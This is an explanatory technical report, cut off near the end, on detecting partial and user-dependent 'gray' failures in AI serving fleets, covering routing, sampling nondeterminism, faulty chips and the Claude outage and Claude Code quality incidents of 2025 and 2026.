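# Detecting partial and user-dependent failures in deployed AI model fleets

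## How a large AI service answers a request, and what a gray failure is

A gray failure is a fault that users of a computer system experience while the system's own failure detectors report that the system is healthy. The term comes from research on cloud computing, where engineers had learned to handle machines that crash much better than machines that only partly work.

Large AI services can have the same problem. The models behind a chatbot or coding assistant run on a serving fleet, which is all the machines and software that answer requests to a company's AI models. A fault in one part of the fleet can make answers worse for some users, regions or applications without affecting the rest. In August and September 2025, for example, three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models, according to InfoQ (2025). Operators look for such faults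 by sending test prompts with known answers, releasing a change to a small share of traffic first (a canary release), comparing groups within live traffic, and reading complaints. Customers and researchers also test the services from outside.

### From question to answer

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant why a test fails. The application passes the question to the product layer, the software around the model, which adds it to a much longer input. According to OpenAI's documentation, that input starts with a hidden system message containing OpenAI's standing instructions, followed by descriptions of the tools the model may use, the application developer's instructions, and the conversation so far.

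The product layer also fixes settings that users may never look at. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sends a default "effort" level with each request, which governs how long the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to changes in this layer. The interface that outside programs use to call the models directly kept working normally. So two people who type the same words may well send the model different inputs. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that the second request is then not really a repeat of the first.

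Next the service checks who is asking, which models their plan covers, and whether they have reached a limit. Filters screen both the prompt and the response for harmful content. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes 3.8% of the serious incidents in Microsoft's records up to February 2024 to malfunctioning filters. Some let harmful text through, and others blocked harmless prompts.

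When the fleet is busy, the service may refuse a request at this point, a step called admission control. *Simulate Before You Scale* (Guhathakurta, Toslali and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used serving platform that accepts every request until the machines are nearly full, then drops lower-priority ones. So under heavy load, whether a user gets an answer can depend on the priority of their account.

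An admitted request reaches a router, which picks the machines that will answer it. The request's route is the sequence of components it passes through, from the application to the chip that computes the answer. A big fleet holds many copies of the same model, and operators run them in server groups, which are sets of machines with the same hardware, software and configuration. Routers usually choose a copy that is lightly loaded or has recently processed similar text. They rely on periodic snapshots of each copy's queue and memory, which go out of date. If ten requests arrive between two snapshots, a simple load balancer sends all ten to the copy that looked idle in the earlier snapshot.

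Routers favor sending requests with similar text to the same machine because of caching. Models read and write text in tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), and for each token the chip computes intermediate results that it needs again for every later token. A prompt cache keeps these results so that a later request with the same opening can reuse them. OpenAI's caches sit on individual machines, so a request benefits only if the router sends it to a machine that has exactly the same opening saved.

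That gives operators a reason for sticky routing, which means sending a user's or session's later requests to the same server group as the first. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model providers, keeps using the same provider after a cached request, but not necessarily the same server group. OpenAI routes by current load and by a hash (a short numerical fingerprint) of the opening tokens. Above about 15 requests a minute, some requests can go to other machines, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that related requests stay together. Where routing is sticky, a fault in one server group repeatedly affects the same people.

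On the chosen machine, the chip first processes the whole input at once (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decode). It handles requests from many users together in a batch, and each step yields one token for every request in the decode phase. A step lasts as long as its slowest part, so another user's very long document can delay the programmer's answer. When memory fills, the software suspends some requests and later has to reload or recompute their intermediate results.

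Each decode step ends in a choice from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Hydari and Iqbal set out the arithmetic. The model condenses the input so far into a list of numbers, the vector $h$. Every token $i$ in the vocabulary has a learned vector $w_i$ of the same length, and multiplying the two gives that token a score, $z_i = w_i \cdot h$. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

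$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is a setting called temperature. A low value concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens and a high value spreads it out. If there are only three candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the temperature is 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Some services return the logarithm of a token's probability, called its log probability, along with the answer.

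The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the input, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In the example, about a quarter of runs would continue with the second-ranked token, and the rest of the answer might then differ. The draw uses a pseudo-random generator, so someone who controls the whole machine can repeat a run exactly by fixing the model, the input, the settings, the generator's state and the numerical details of the computation.

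Customers of a hosted service have no such control, partly because of batching. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computer arithmetic rounds, a different order can give a slightly different sum. That difference can be enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

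Finally, the service sends the answer back to the application, usually as a stream of small pieces, along with a status code from HTTP, the web's transfer protocol. Code 200 means that the request succeeded, in the sense that the server processed it and sent a reply, but it doesn't show whether the reply explains the failing test.

### The gray-failure model

Theorists of reliable computing long used two models of component failure. A fail-stop component either works correctly or stops, while a Byzantine component may do anything. In *Gray Failure* (2017), Huang, Guo and colleagues described a condition between the two, in which a component appears to work but has a serious problem. For example, a network switch may drop packets at random, or a disk may fail now and then. In their experience, such failures were behind most service incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

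Their model starts with a system, such as a storage service, and the applications that depend on it. An application can be a web program, another system or a person. An observer checks the system's health by sending probes and collecting reports, and a reactor acts on the result, for instance by restarting a machine or routing traffic around it. One program may fill two of these roles.

The applications gather evidence about the system too, simply by using it. Differential observability is the condition in which different parties, such as a monitor and a user, see different states of the same system. Either side can find the system working or failing, which makes four combinations:

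| | Observer reports the system healthy | Observer reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| All applications find it working | Healthy, perhaps with a minor hidden fault | Fault tolerance is working, or the report is a false alarm |
| At least one application finds it failing | **Gray failure** | Crash or other plain failure |

A system is in gray failure if even one application has a problem that the system's monitoring misses, and nothing then prompts the reactor to act. *Gray failures*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives an example in which three applications use a system whose average response times for them are 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds. The overall average is 53 milliseconds, and the operator has set an alarm at 60. The first application's average then rises to 70 milliseconds, a 40% increase that might exceed the application's time limit. The overall average rises to just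 under 60, so the alarm does not go off. Finer alarms, such as one for each data-centre zone, can catch problems that a single alarm on the average misses.

Automatic repair can make a gray failure worse. Huang and colleagues describe a case in Azure's storage service, where a manager program tracked which storage nodes were healthy and sent them new data. One node ran low on free space but still passed the manager's checks, so the manager kept sending it data, and some customers' virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) got errors. Then a write crashed the node. The manager detected the crash, restarted the node, found it healthy and sent it more data, and the node crashed again.

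After repeated crashes, the manager classed the node as broken and removed it. The remaining nodes then had to store new copies of its data, which strained them and pushed more of them into the same condition. Restarting can fix a crashed machine but doesn't help a full one. In terms of the table, the node moved back and forth between gray failure and plain failure. The manager acted only during the plain failures, and by the time it detected the serious problem that customers were seeing, it was too late.

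Adding core switches to Azure's data-centre network protected it against crashes but made a search engine slower. Traffic could bypass a switch that crashed, but a switch that dropped some packets at random stayed in use because its neighbours detected no fault. This hardly affected a simple web server, since each of its requests crossed only one core switch. A search engine splits each query among many machines and waits for all of them, so most queries crossed every core switch. If each of $n$ switches independently delays a query with probability $p$, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p$ = 1%, that is about 10% with 10 switches and 39% with 50.

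### Poor detectors, and health that is hard to define

Some gray failures go unnoticed only because the detector is poor. The 2024 talk *Gray Failure* (Huang and Li) describes one in ZooKeeper, software that coordinates the machines in a cluster. One machine, the leader, handles all writes. A temporary network problem left part of the leader stuck, and clients' writes hung. A different part of the program kept sending heartbeats, the regular signals that show the other machines the leader is alive. The leader also still answered the standard health check, a simple "are you OK?" message, so the other machines never elected a new leader. A working coordination service clearly has to accept writes, and a detector that tried one would have caught the fault.

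In other cases people disagree about what counts as healthy. Some engineers consider a network that loses 2% of its packets to be failing, while others consider it normal. Mogul and Wilkes (2019), drawing on their work at Google, call numerical targets for service health "insanely hard to specify" in *Nines are Not Enough*. Even the uptime of a virtual machine is ambiguous, because the machine could count as up once the provider has allocated it, once its operating system runs, or once somebody can reach it from the internet. Customers also have different needs. A monthly total of bad minutes treats many short outages like one long one, but some programs take a long time to recover from even a short outage. A person at a cash machine, on the other hand, might rather wait fifteen extra seconds than come back another day.

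AI services belong mostly with these harder cases. A ZooKeeper leader that can't complete a write has a problem, but a model that gives a wrong answer may be healthy, because healthy models get some answers wrong and might get the same question right on a second try. Sampling makes answers vary by design, and batching adds unintended variation. A single bad answer is therefore very weak evidence of a fault. A fault shows up as a change in how often bad answers occur, and someone has to decide how large a change matters.

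A service also returns no error code when the answer is bad. In 14.5% of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed, the model ran and the service returned an invalid result without an error. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) calls failures of this kind silent, and those that produce errors, crashes or timeouts loud.

They ran into a silent failure while stress-testing a gateway, a program that passes requests on to several model providers. Two processes handled the same conversation at the same time. Each read the history, added a turn and saved the result, and the second save erased the turn that the first had added. From then on the model worked from a conversation with a hole in it. Every request returned code 200, and response times and error rates looked normal. Pandey and Singh noticed only because a separate test of conversational consistency gave worse scores.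 (They work for a gateway vendor, and their catalogue has five entries, so it is better evidence of how silent failures arise than of how common they are.)

For many requests, nobody can write down the right answer in advance. The programmer's failing test may have several good fixes, and two experienced reviewers may disagree about whether a given one is good enough. Bad answers can also read well. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) examined 22 incidents in a personal assistant built on language models and coined the term "fail-plausible" for the most dangerous ones. In one, a logging bug put an error page into a cache of source material, and the model wrote it up as a confident industry analysis of a crisis that had never happened. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. Wu's system had a single operator, though, and because the study included only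 incidents that the automatic checks had missed for a time, the figure doesn't measure how often such checks succeed.

Humans, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents in Chen and colleagues' data, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Part of this gap comes from poor monitoring rather than from the nature of AI answers. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from monitors for other kinds of service. Some incidents also involved faulty GPUs, the chips that run the models, which could produce gibberish that a fairly simple automatic check can recognise. A fall in the share of good answers from 90% to 80% is much harder to recognise.

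### An invented fleet for the calculations

This report uses one invented fleet to compare ways of detecting such a fall. The fleet's numbers are round so that the arithmetic is easy to check.

The fleet has 50 equal server groups and handles 1,000,000 requests a day, 10 from each of 100,000 users. Each group therefore handles 20,000 requests a day. The success rate, meaning the share of answers scored as good by whatever method is in use, is 90% in every group. Then a fault lowers it to 80% in only one group. That group now gives an average of 4,000 bad answers a day, up from 2,000.

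Unlike the invented fleet, real fleets have groups of different sizes, some customers who send far more requests than others, and scoring methods that make mistakes. Requests in the invented fleet also succeed or fail independently. In practice, one person's requests tend to resemble each other, so the example probably makes a fault look easier to detect than it would be.

The router determines who receives the 2,000 extra bad answers. If it assigns every request to a group at random, the average user reaches the faulty group once every five days. If routing is fully sticky by user, 2,000 users send all their requests to the faulty group and get two bad answers a day on average instead of one, while service for the other 98,000 is unchanged.

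## Faults in routing, hardware and compilers that reach only some requests

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the fullest public account of a partial fault in an AI service. It covers the three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. These bugs were in routing and in the software that computes the answers, whereas the Claude Code faults of 2026 were in the product layer.

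Anthropic offers Claude, from smallest to largest, as Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own interface or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. The models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised code, so engineers have to check a change to the fleet on every platform and in every configuration. The three bugs affected different parts of this fleet at overlapping times.

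| Fault | Models | Where | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | Mostly Anthropic's own platform | 5 August to 4 September, with the last corrections on 18 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | TPU servers behind Anthropic's own interface | 25 to 28 August (Opus), 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Faulty top-k selection | Haiku 3.5, possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | TPU servers behind Anthropic's own interface | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) to 4 September (Haiku) or 12 September (Opus) |

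### Short requests on long-context servers

Anthropic was preparing a version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once, and had configured some servers for it. On 5 August the router began sending some ordinary short requests, about 0.8% of all Sonnet 4 requests, to those servers. The answers to these requests were worse, but Anthropic didn't explain what in the long-context configuration caused this.

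Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong kind of server, 20 times the original share. Shifting load between servers is safe only if they all give equally good answers, and because these didn't, the change exposed far more people to what had been a small fault.

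Misrouting was much rarer on the two clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the incident had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

The 30% is so much higher than the 0.8% partly because it counts people rather than requests. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted, and a coding session can easily contain that many. Anthropic's requests were not independent, though, because its routing was sticky and follow-up messages probably went to the same wrong server.

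Engineers deployed a corrected routing rule on 4 September. It reached all of Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and Bedrock by 18 September. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), had already listed the problem as resolved on 9 September.

### Sticky routing in the invented fleet

In the invented fleet, the faulty group handles 2% of requests however the router assigns them. The routing rule only changes how those requests fall among users. With random routing, each of a user's ten daily requests has a 98% chance of avoiding the faulty group, so the chance of reaching it at least once in a day is

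$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18.3\%$$

About 18,300 of the 100,000 users send at least one request to the faulty group. About 16,700 of them send exactly one, and fewer than 100 send three or more. With fully sticky routing, 2,000 users send all ten of their requests there and everyone else sends none.

Many real services fall in between, because they keep a session on one server group but may assign the user's next session to another. The table includes a case where each user has two sessions a day of five requests each.

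| Routing | Users who reach the faulty group in a day | Requests each usually sends there | Users who reach it within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random for each request | 18.3% | 1 of 10 | 99.8% |
| Sticky by session | 4.0% | 5 of 10 | 70% |
| Sticky by user | 2.0% | 10 of 10 | 2.0% |

Every row describes the same 2,000 extra bad answers a day. Over a month, random routing raises the average user's bad answers from 30 to 30.6, which nobody would notice. Routing that is sticky by user raises the count from 30 to 60 for 2,000 people, who have good reason to complain.

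Even so, their complaints would be hard to pick out at first. A user gets three or more bad answers on about 7% of days in a healthy group and 32% of days in the faulty one. But the healthy groups have 49 times as many users, so on a typical day about 6,900 of their users get that many bad answers, compared with about 640 in the faulty group. If all of them complained, more than nine in ten complaints would come from people whose service was working normally.

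Anthropic's 30% figure measures reach, like the percentages in the table's first column. The company acknowledged that sticky routing made the problem worse for some users, but it didn't say how many.

### Corrupted output on TPU servers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some of its TPU servers. It caused an error in an optimisation meant to speed up generation, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to an English question might include a Thai greeting, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Engineers found the cause and reversed the change on 2 September. They also added a check for unexpected characters to the release process.

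This bug left the most obvious traces of the three. A reader can see that a Thai word doesn't belong in an English paragraph without knowing the right answer, and a simple program can count such words. Sonnet 4 users still had the problem for eight days. The new check also covers only part of the problem, because the bug caused syntax errors too, and these usually consist of ordinary characters.

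### How the likeliest token disappeared

The top-k fault affected the last step of generation, in which the software draws the next token. Claude uses top-p sampling. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold (usually 0.99 or 0.999), and draws only from those. This excludes the many unlikely tokens that would make the text absurd.

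Ranking the tokens is hard because the models are too large for one chip and run on tens of chips or more, which have to exchange data to produce a single ranking. Anthropic used approximate top-k, which finds the $k$ most likely tokens faster by allowing occasional mistakes among the least likely candidates. Those mistakes almost never matter, but a mistake about the most likely token is serious. In the earlier example with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, losing the first token would raise the other two to about 73% and 27%, so every draw would give a token that the model had ranked lower.

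Anthropic had encountered a related problem in December 2024, when its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, where it should always pick that token. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The model computed probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format, but the TPU's vector processors natively use fp32, a more precise 32-bit format. The compiler, which translates the model's code into chip instructions, converted some operations to fp32 for speed. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as most likely used slightly different numbers.

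In a simplified example, the most likely token might have a probability of 0.6670, which rounds up to about 0.6680 in bf16. If one step uses the rounded number as a cutoff and another compares the unrounded probabilities with it, the token falls below a cutoff derived from its own probability.

In late August, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed the rounding problem, and its engineers removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a separate bug in the approximate top-k operation, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Test code reproduced the error on a TPU but gave the right answer on a CPU. On the TPU, the error came and went depending on which operations ran before or after top-k and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the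 next.

Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so this bug's frequency may well have varied with load. Many users had suspected Anthropic of lowering quality at busy times to save money, and Anthropic insisted that it never lowers quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Anthropic could have had no such policy and still had a bug that appeared more often when the service was busy. It didn't publish the batch sizes involved, so outsiders can't tell whether the bug's frequency did vary with load.

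Engineers reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. They did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users described symptoms that fitted the bug. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. Exact top-k had become fast enough to use, so they replaced the approximate version with it and moved more of the calculation to fp32.

### Why the diagnosis took weeks

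Anthropic already ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks before releases. Engineers also tested changes by hand and released them to a small group first. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if a stray token leads to a bad line of code and Claude then fixes it, the final program can still pass a test that scores only the end result.

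The company also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary even when nothing is wrong. It ran evaluations regularly, but not continuously on the production systems that served users. A test sent straight to a correctly configured server can't detect that the router is sending other people's requests to the wrong servers.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects people who share private code or medical questions with Claude, but engineers often couldn't see the exchanges they needed. Access would have helped most with the corrupted output, where the evidence was in the text, and less with the top-k bug, since the same prompt could succeed on a second try.

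The overlap between the bugs also made the reports seem contradictory, because symptoms and their rates varied by platform and many people had no trouble at all. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two because it had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software, and promised to run quality checks continuously in production. It also planned tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. All the figures for the incident come from the company's own records, which outsiders can't check, though the figures are unusually specific and several reflect badly on the company.

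### Chips that compute wrong results

Anthropic attributed its failures to software and configuration, and nothing in its account suggests that any chip was defective. Chips can also be at fault. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner et al., 2021) describes processor cores (the units that execute instructions) that passed the manufacturer's tests but sometimes computed wrong results. These "mercurial" cores are extremely rare, but a large fleet contains enough of them to cause trouble. The defect may affect only one component of the processor, so a small change to a program can make the errors appear or disappear.

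Engineers call this silent data corruption because the computer raises no error and later steps use the wrong number as if it were right. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for older kinds of random bit errors. It attributes the increase to the density of modern AI chips. If one chip in a thousand were faulty at any given time, about 3% of model copies running on 32 chips each would use at least one faulty chip.

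*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports a median of 916,000 wrong results per billion hours of checked running time for AI chips already known to be defective. That is far more than radiation causes, but it is only one error in about 1,090 hours, or 45 days. A chip with that error rate might occasionally spoil an answer, but it couldn't plausibly lower a server group's success rate from 90% to 80%.

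Memory faults can affect a model for longer than errors in a single calculation. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) compared the two by introducing faults at random places in language models. A calculation error passed quickly. It did the most damage while the model was producing its first token, in tests where that token decided whether the answer was correct. A memory fault changed the model's weights, the learned numbers it uses for every token, so accuracy stayed lower throughout the run. On a real server, a corrupted weight could affect every request to that copy of the model until someone reloads it.

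Such an error has more chances to spread in an agent, which carries out a task in many steps. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) focuses on corrupted weights because an agent uses the same weights at every step. The next step can then start from a subtly wrong output, even one that reads well.

However, simulated faults may not closely resemble real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million simulator hours to model faults in a GPU's individual logic gates. Most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit. Other faults turned numbers into zero, infinity or "not a number", and the errors formed regular patterns that matched the groups in which a GPU runs its threads. Experiments that flip one random bit at a time are therefore probably a poor model of a defective chip.

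Meta looks for bad chips in three ways. A program called Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Another, Ripple, runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. The third, Hardware Sentinel, looks for cores on which programs fail unusually often, without running any tests. Meta found that Hardware Sentinel did 41% better than the methods based on testing.

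Tests have an obvious weakness here, since an error may occur only with particular data, at a particular temperature or voltage, or after months of wear. (Older hardware also played a part in complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.)

Checking a chip's real work can catch some faults that tests miss, but the checks must not slow that work much. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* describes a system that runs a light check first and a definitive one only if something looks wrong. It slowed training by 0.86% and found 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or about one per 300 years of GPU running time. Like most field data on AI chips, these figures come from training. They show that faulty chips exist in AI fleets, but they don't measure how often a user gets an answer from one.

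Meta says that in services that answer users, anomaly detectors can find large errors fairly easily, but small ones may take hundreds of engineers to trace. The affected machines can't safely return to service until someone has found the faulty machine.

### Harmless differences that look like faults

Healthy chips can also give different results from each other, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bf16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. In fp32, both orders give the same result.

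A model does a vast number of such additions. Different chips split them up differently, and so does the same chip at different batch sizes. The resulting small differences carry through the rest of the calculation and into later tokens, as *LLM-42* (2026) explains. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that identifies varying load as the main reason hosted models give different answers to the same prompt. The finding applies to TPUs and CPUs as well as GPUs.

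In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, always choosing the most likely token to rule out random sampling. Depending on the model and benchmark, the answer text differed between at least two GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems. On a single GPU, different batches alone changed up to about 25% of the outputs.

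Whether a token changes depends on two quantities: how far the top token's score is ahead of the runner-up's, and how much the hardware shifts that gap. The models were usually confident, but at about 1% of positions the two scores were within 0.1 of each other. A switch between GPU types typically shifted the gap by 0.063. Cooper and colleagues' data then imply roughly a 0.3% chance that any given token changes. After the first change the rest of the text may differ, so for an answer of $L$ tokens the chance of a different text is

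$$1-(1-0.003)^L$$

The chance of a difference is about 59% for 300-token answers and 95% for 1,000-token answers. An operator who compares long answers word for word will therefore find differences in almost all of them, even in a healthy fleet.

In the same experiment, one model's standard prompt included the current date, so runs that continued past midnight used different prompts. As a result, up to 37.6% of problems appeared to diverge between GPUs when their outputs would otherwise have matched. The researchers held the date constant for their final measurements.

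Accuracy varies much less than wording, although small tests can make it look unstable. Yuan and colleagues ran models in 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across the 12 runs, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on 30 competition problems but only about 1 point on 500 problems. Luck would produce a similar spread on the smaller test, because scores on 30 independent questions with a 50% chance of success each have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The results therefore don't suggest that any configuration was worse than the others.

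*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes using the exact one-sided McNemar test to distinguish harm from mere change. The operator runs the same questions on two versions and looks only at those that exactly one version got right. If there are 60 such questions and the differences are harmless, each version should get about 30 right. If the new version got 45 wrong and 15 right, the probability of a result at least that bad by chance would be about 7 in 100,000. A version that passes may still be slightly worse, because the test can miss a small loss when the sample is small.

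Operators could also remove much of the variation by fixing the order of the additions. Cooper and colleagues did this for the largest part of the calculation, and in one benchmark only one token in 381,426 still changed between GPU types. But their method doesn't use the fastest circuits on the chip. An earlier method from Thinking Machines Lab, which removes only the effect of batch size, slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%. A company with thousands of busy GPUs therefore has a strong reason to accept the variation.

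When developers accept some variation in a model's outputs, they can more easily dismiss real bugs as noise. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 90 silent errors from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. One bug in vLLM lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 by nearly 30% on a standard benchmark without any warning. In one example, the faulty version calculated the price of a sandwich order in sensible-looking steps and got $100, while a trusted version of the software got $29. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause, a mistake in how the model attends to earlier text.

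To separate bugs from rounding, Gu and colleagues compare the suspect software with the trusted version at each stage of the calculation:

$$R = \frac{\text{distance of the suspect result from the precise result}}{\text{distance of the trusted result from the precise result}}$$

The trusted version runs once in fp32 to give the precise result, and once in the same low precision as the suspect software to give the trusted result in the denominator. If rounding is the only difference, $R$ should stay fairly low. A sharp rise that persists in later stages points to the component where the bug began. On a set of real bugs, the automated system built on this idea found the right cause on the first attempt 80% of the time. It needs access to the model's internal numbers, so an ordinary customer of a hosted service can't use it.

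Rounding can also cause errors when the program's logic is correct. Gu and colleagues attribute 19.4% of the resolved errors they studied to numerical precision alone.

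## Faults that depend on the user's session, settings or account

Two people can request the same model and get answers of different quality even when the machines are healthy. One may have a lower effort setting or a damaged conversation history, or the service may send one person's requests to a weaker model because of a flag on the account. The cause is tied to the user or session, so moving the request to another machine doesn't fix the problem.

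### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into complaints that Claude had become worse at coding. The machines running the models were working normally. Engineers eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the product layer of Claude Code. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Who could get worse results |
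|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Limits on answer length in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Anyone using these models |

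Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium because, at high effort, Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. The company explained its reasons in a message inside the product, and users could switch back with one command. Most never did, even after Anthropic added a notice at startup and a more visible selector, and users continued to complain that Claude Code felt less intelligent. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the decision, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

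The second change contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so on later turns the model has a record of why it made an edit or ran a command. After an hour without activity, however, the session is no longer in the prompt cache, and the model has to process the whole history again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. If a user returns to a session of 900,000 tokens, the first new message uses up a significant part of the user's allowance. Anthropic wanted to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned, so that there would be less history to process.

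The software should have deleted Claude's earlier reasoning only once, when a user returned after a break, but it did so again on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. For example, a programmer comes back from lunch and asks Claude to repair a failing test. Claude works out that another program relies on a certain time-zone setting and decides not to change that setting. A few turns later, the history still contains Claude's edits but not the reasons for them, so Claude may change the setting after all. If a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, that also started a new turn, and Claude lost even its reasoning about the task in progress. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool.

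Anthropic believes that the bug behind the complaints about intelligence also caused seemingly unrelated complaints about usage limits running out too fast. After each deletion, the conversation no longer matched the cached version, so the affected requests kept missing the cache. As a result, a change meant to save tokens used more of them.

To shorten Opus 4.7's long answers, the third change added a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, so Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation), using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed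 the instruction on 20 April.

InfoQ describes this as a 3% drop in quality, which is too broad because the figure comes from a single evaluation. A drop that small is also hard to distinguish from chance. If a model solves about 80% of the tasks in a 500-task test, and chance affects each task independently, a second run of the same system would score at least 3 points lower than the first about 12% of the time. Anthropic didn't publish the size of its evaluation, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the figure is.

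### Why the three changes looked like one decline

Suppose two programmers both use Opus 4.6. The first keeps the default settings, finishes every session in one sitting, and gets weaker answers from 4 March to 7 April and perhaps again from 16 to 20 April. The second has chosen high effort and leaves sessions open overnight. For the second programmer, Claude works normally until 26 March and is then forgetful until 10 April. On 8 April, the first programmer would say the problem was over while the second was still experiencing it.

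Together, such reports from thousands of users give a vague impression that Claude is sometimes worse. From 11 to 15 April, none of the three changes was active in the current version, although people who hadn't installed the 10 April release may still have had the deletion bug. A few days later, the length limits led to new complaints. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback, the same difficulty it had in August 2025.

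Stella Laurenzo, a Claude user, published an audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it towards editing straight away, and that it reasoned less deeply. This is good evidence of a real change, but it doesn't identify the cause, because either lower effort or missing reasoning could have this effect.

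Comparing machines wouldn't have helped either. Suppose that 2% of requests in the invented fleet come from damaged sessions, spread evenly over the 50 server groups, and that the success rate for those requests falls from 90% to 80%. The total is again 2,000 extra bad answers a day, but each group produces only 40 of them on top of its usual 2,000. Every group's success rate falls to 89.8%, so no group looks worse than the others.

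### How two experiments hid the bug from staff

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A test that starts a new session and finishes within minutes never reaches that state.

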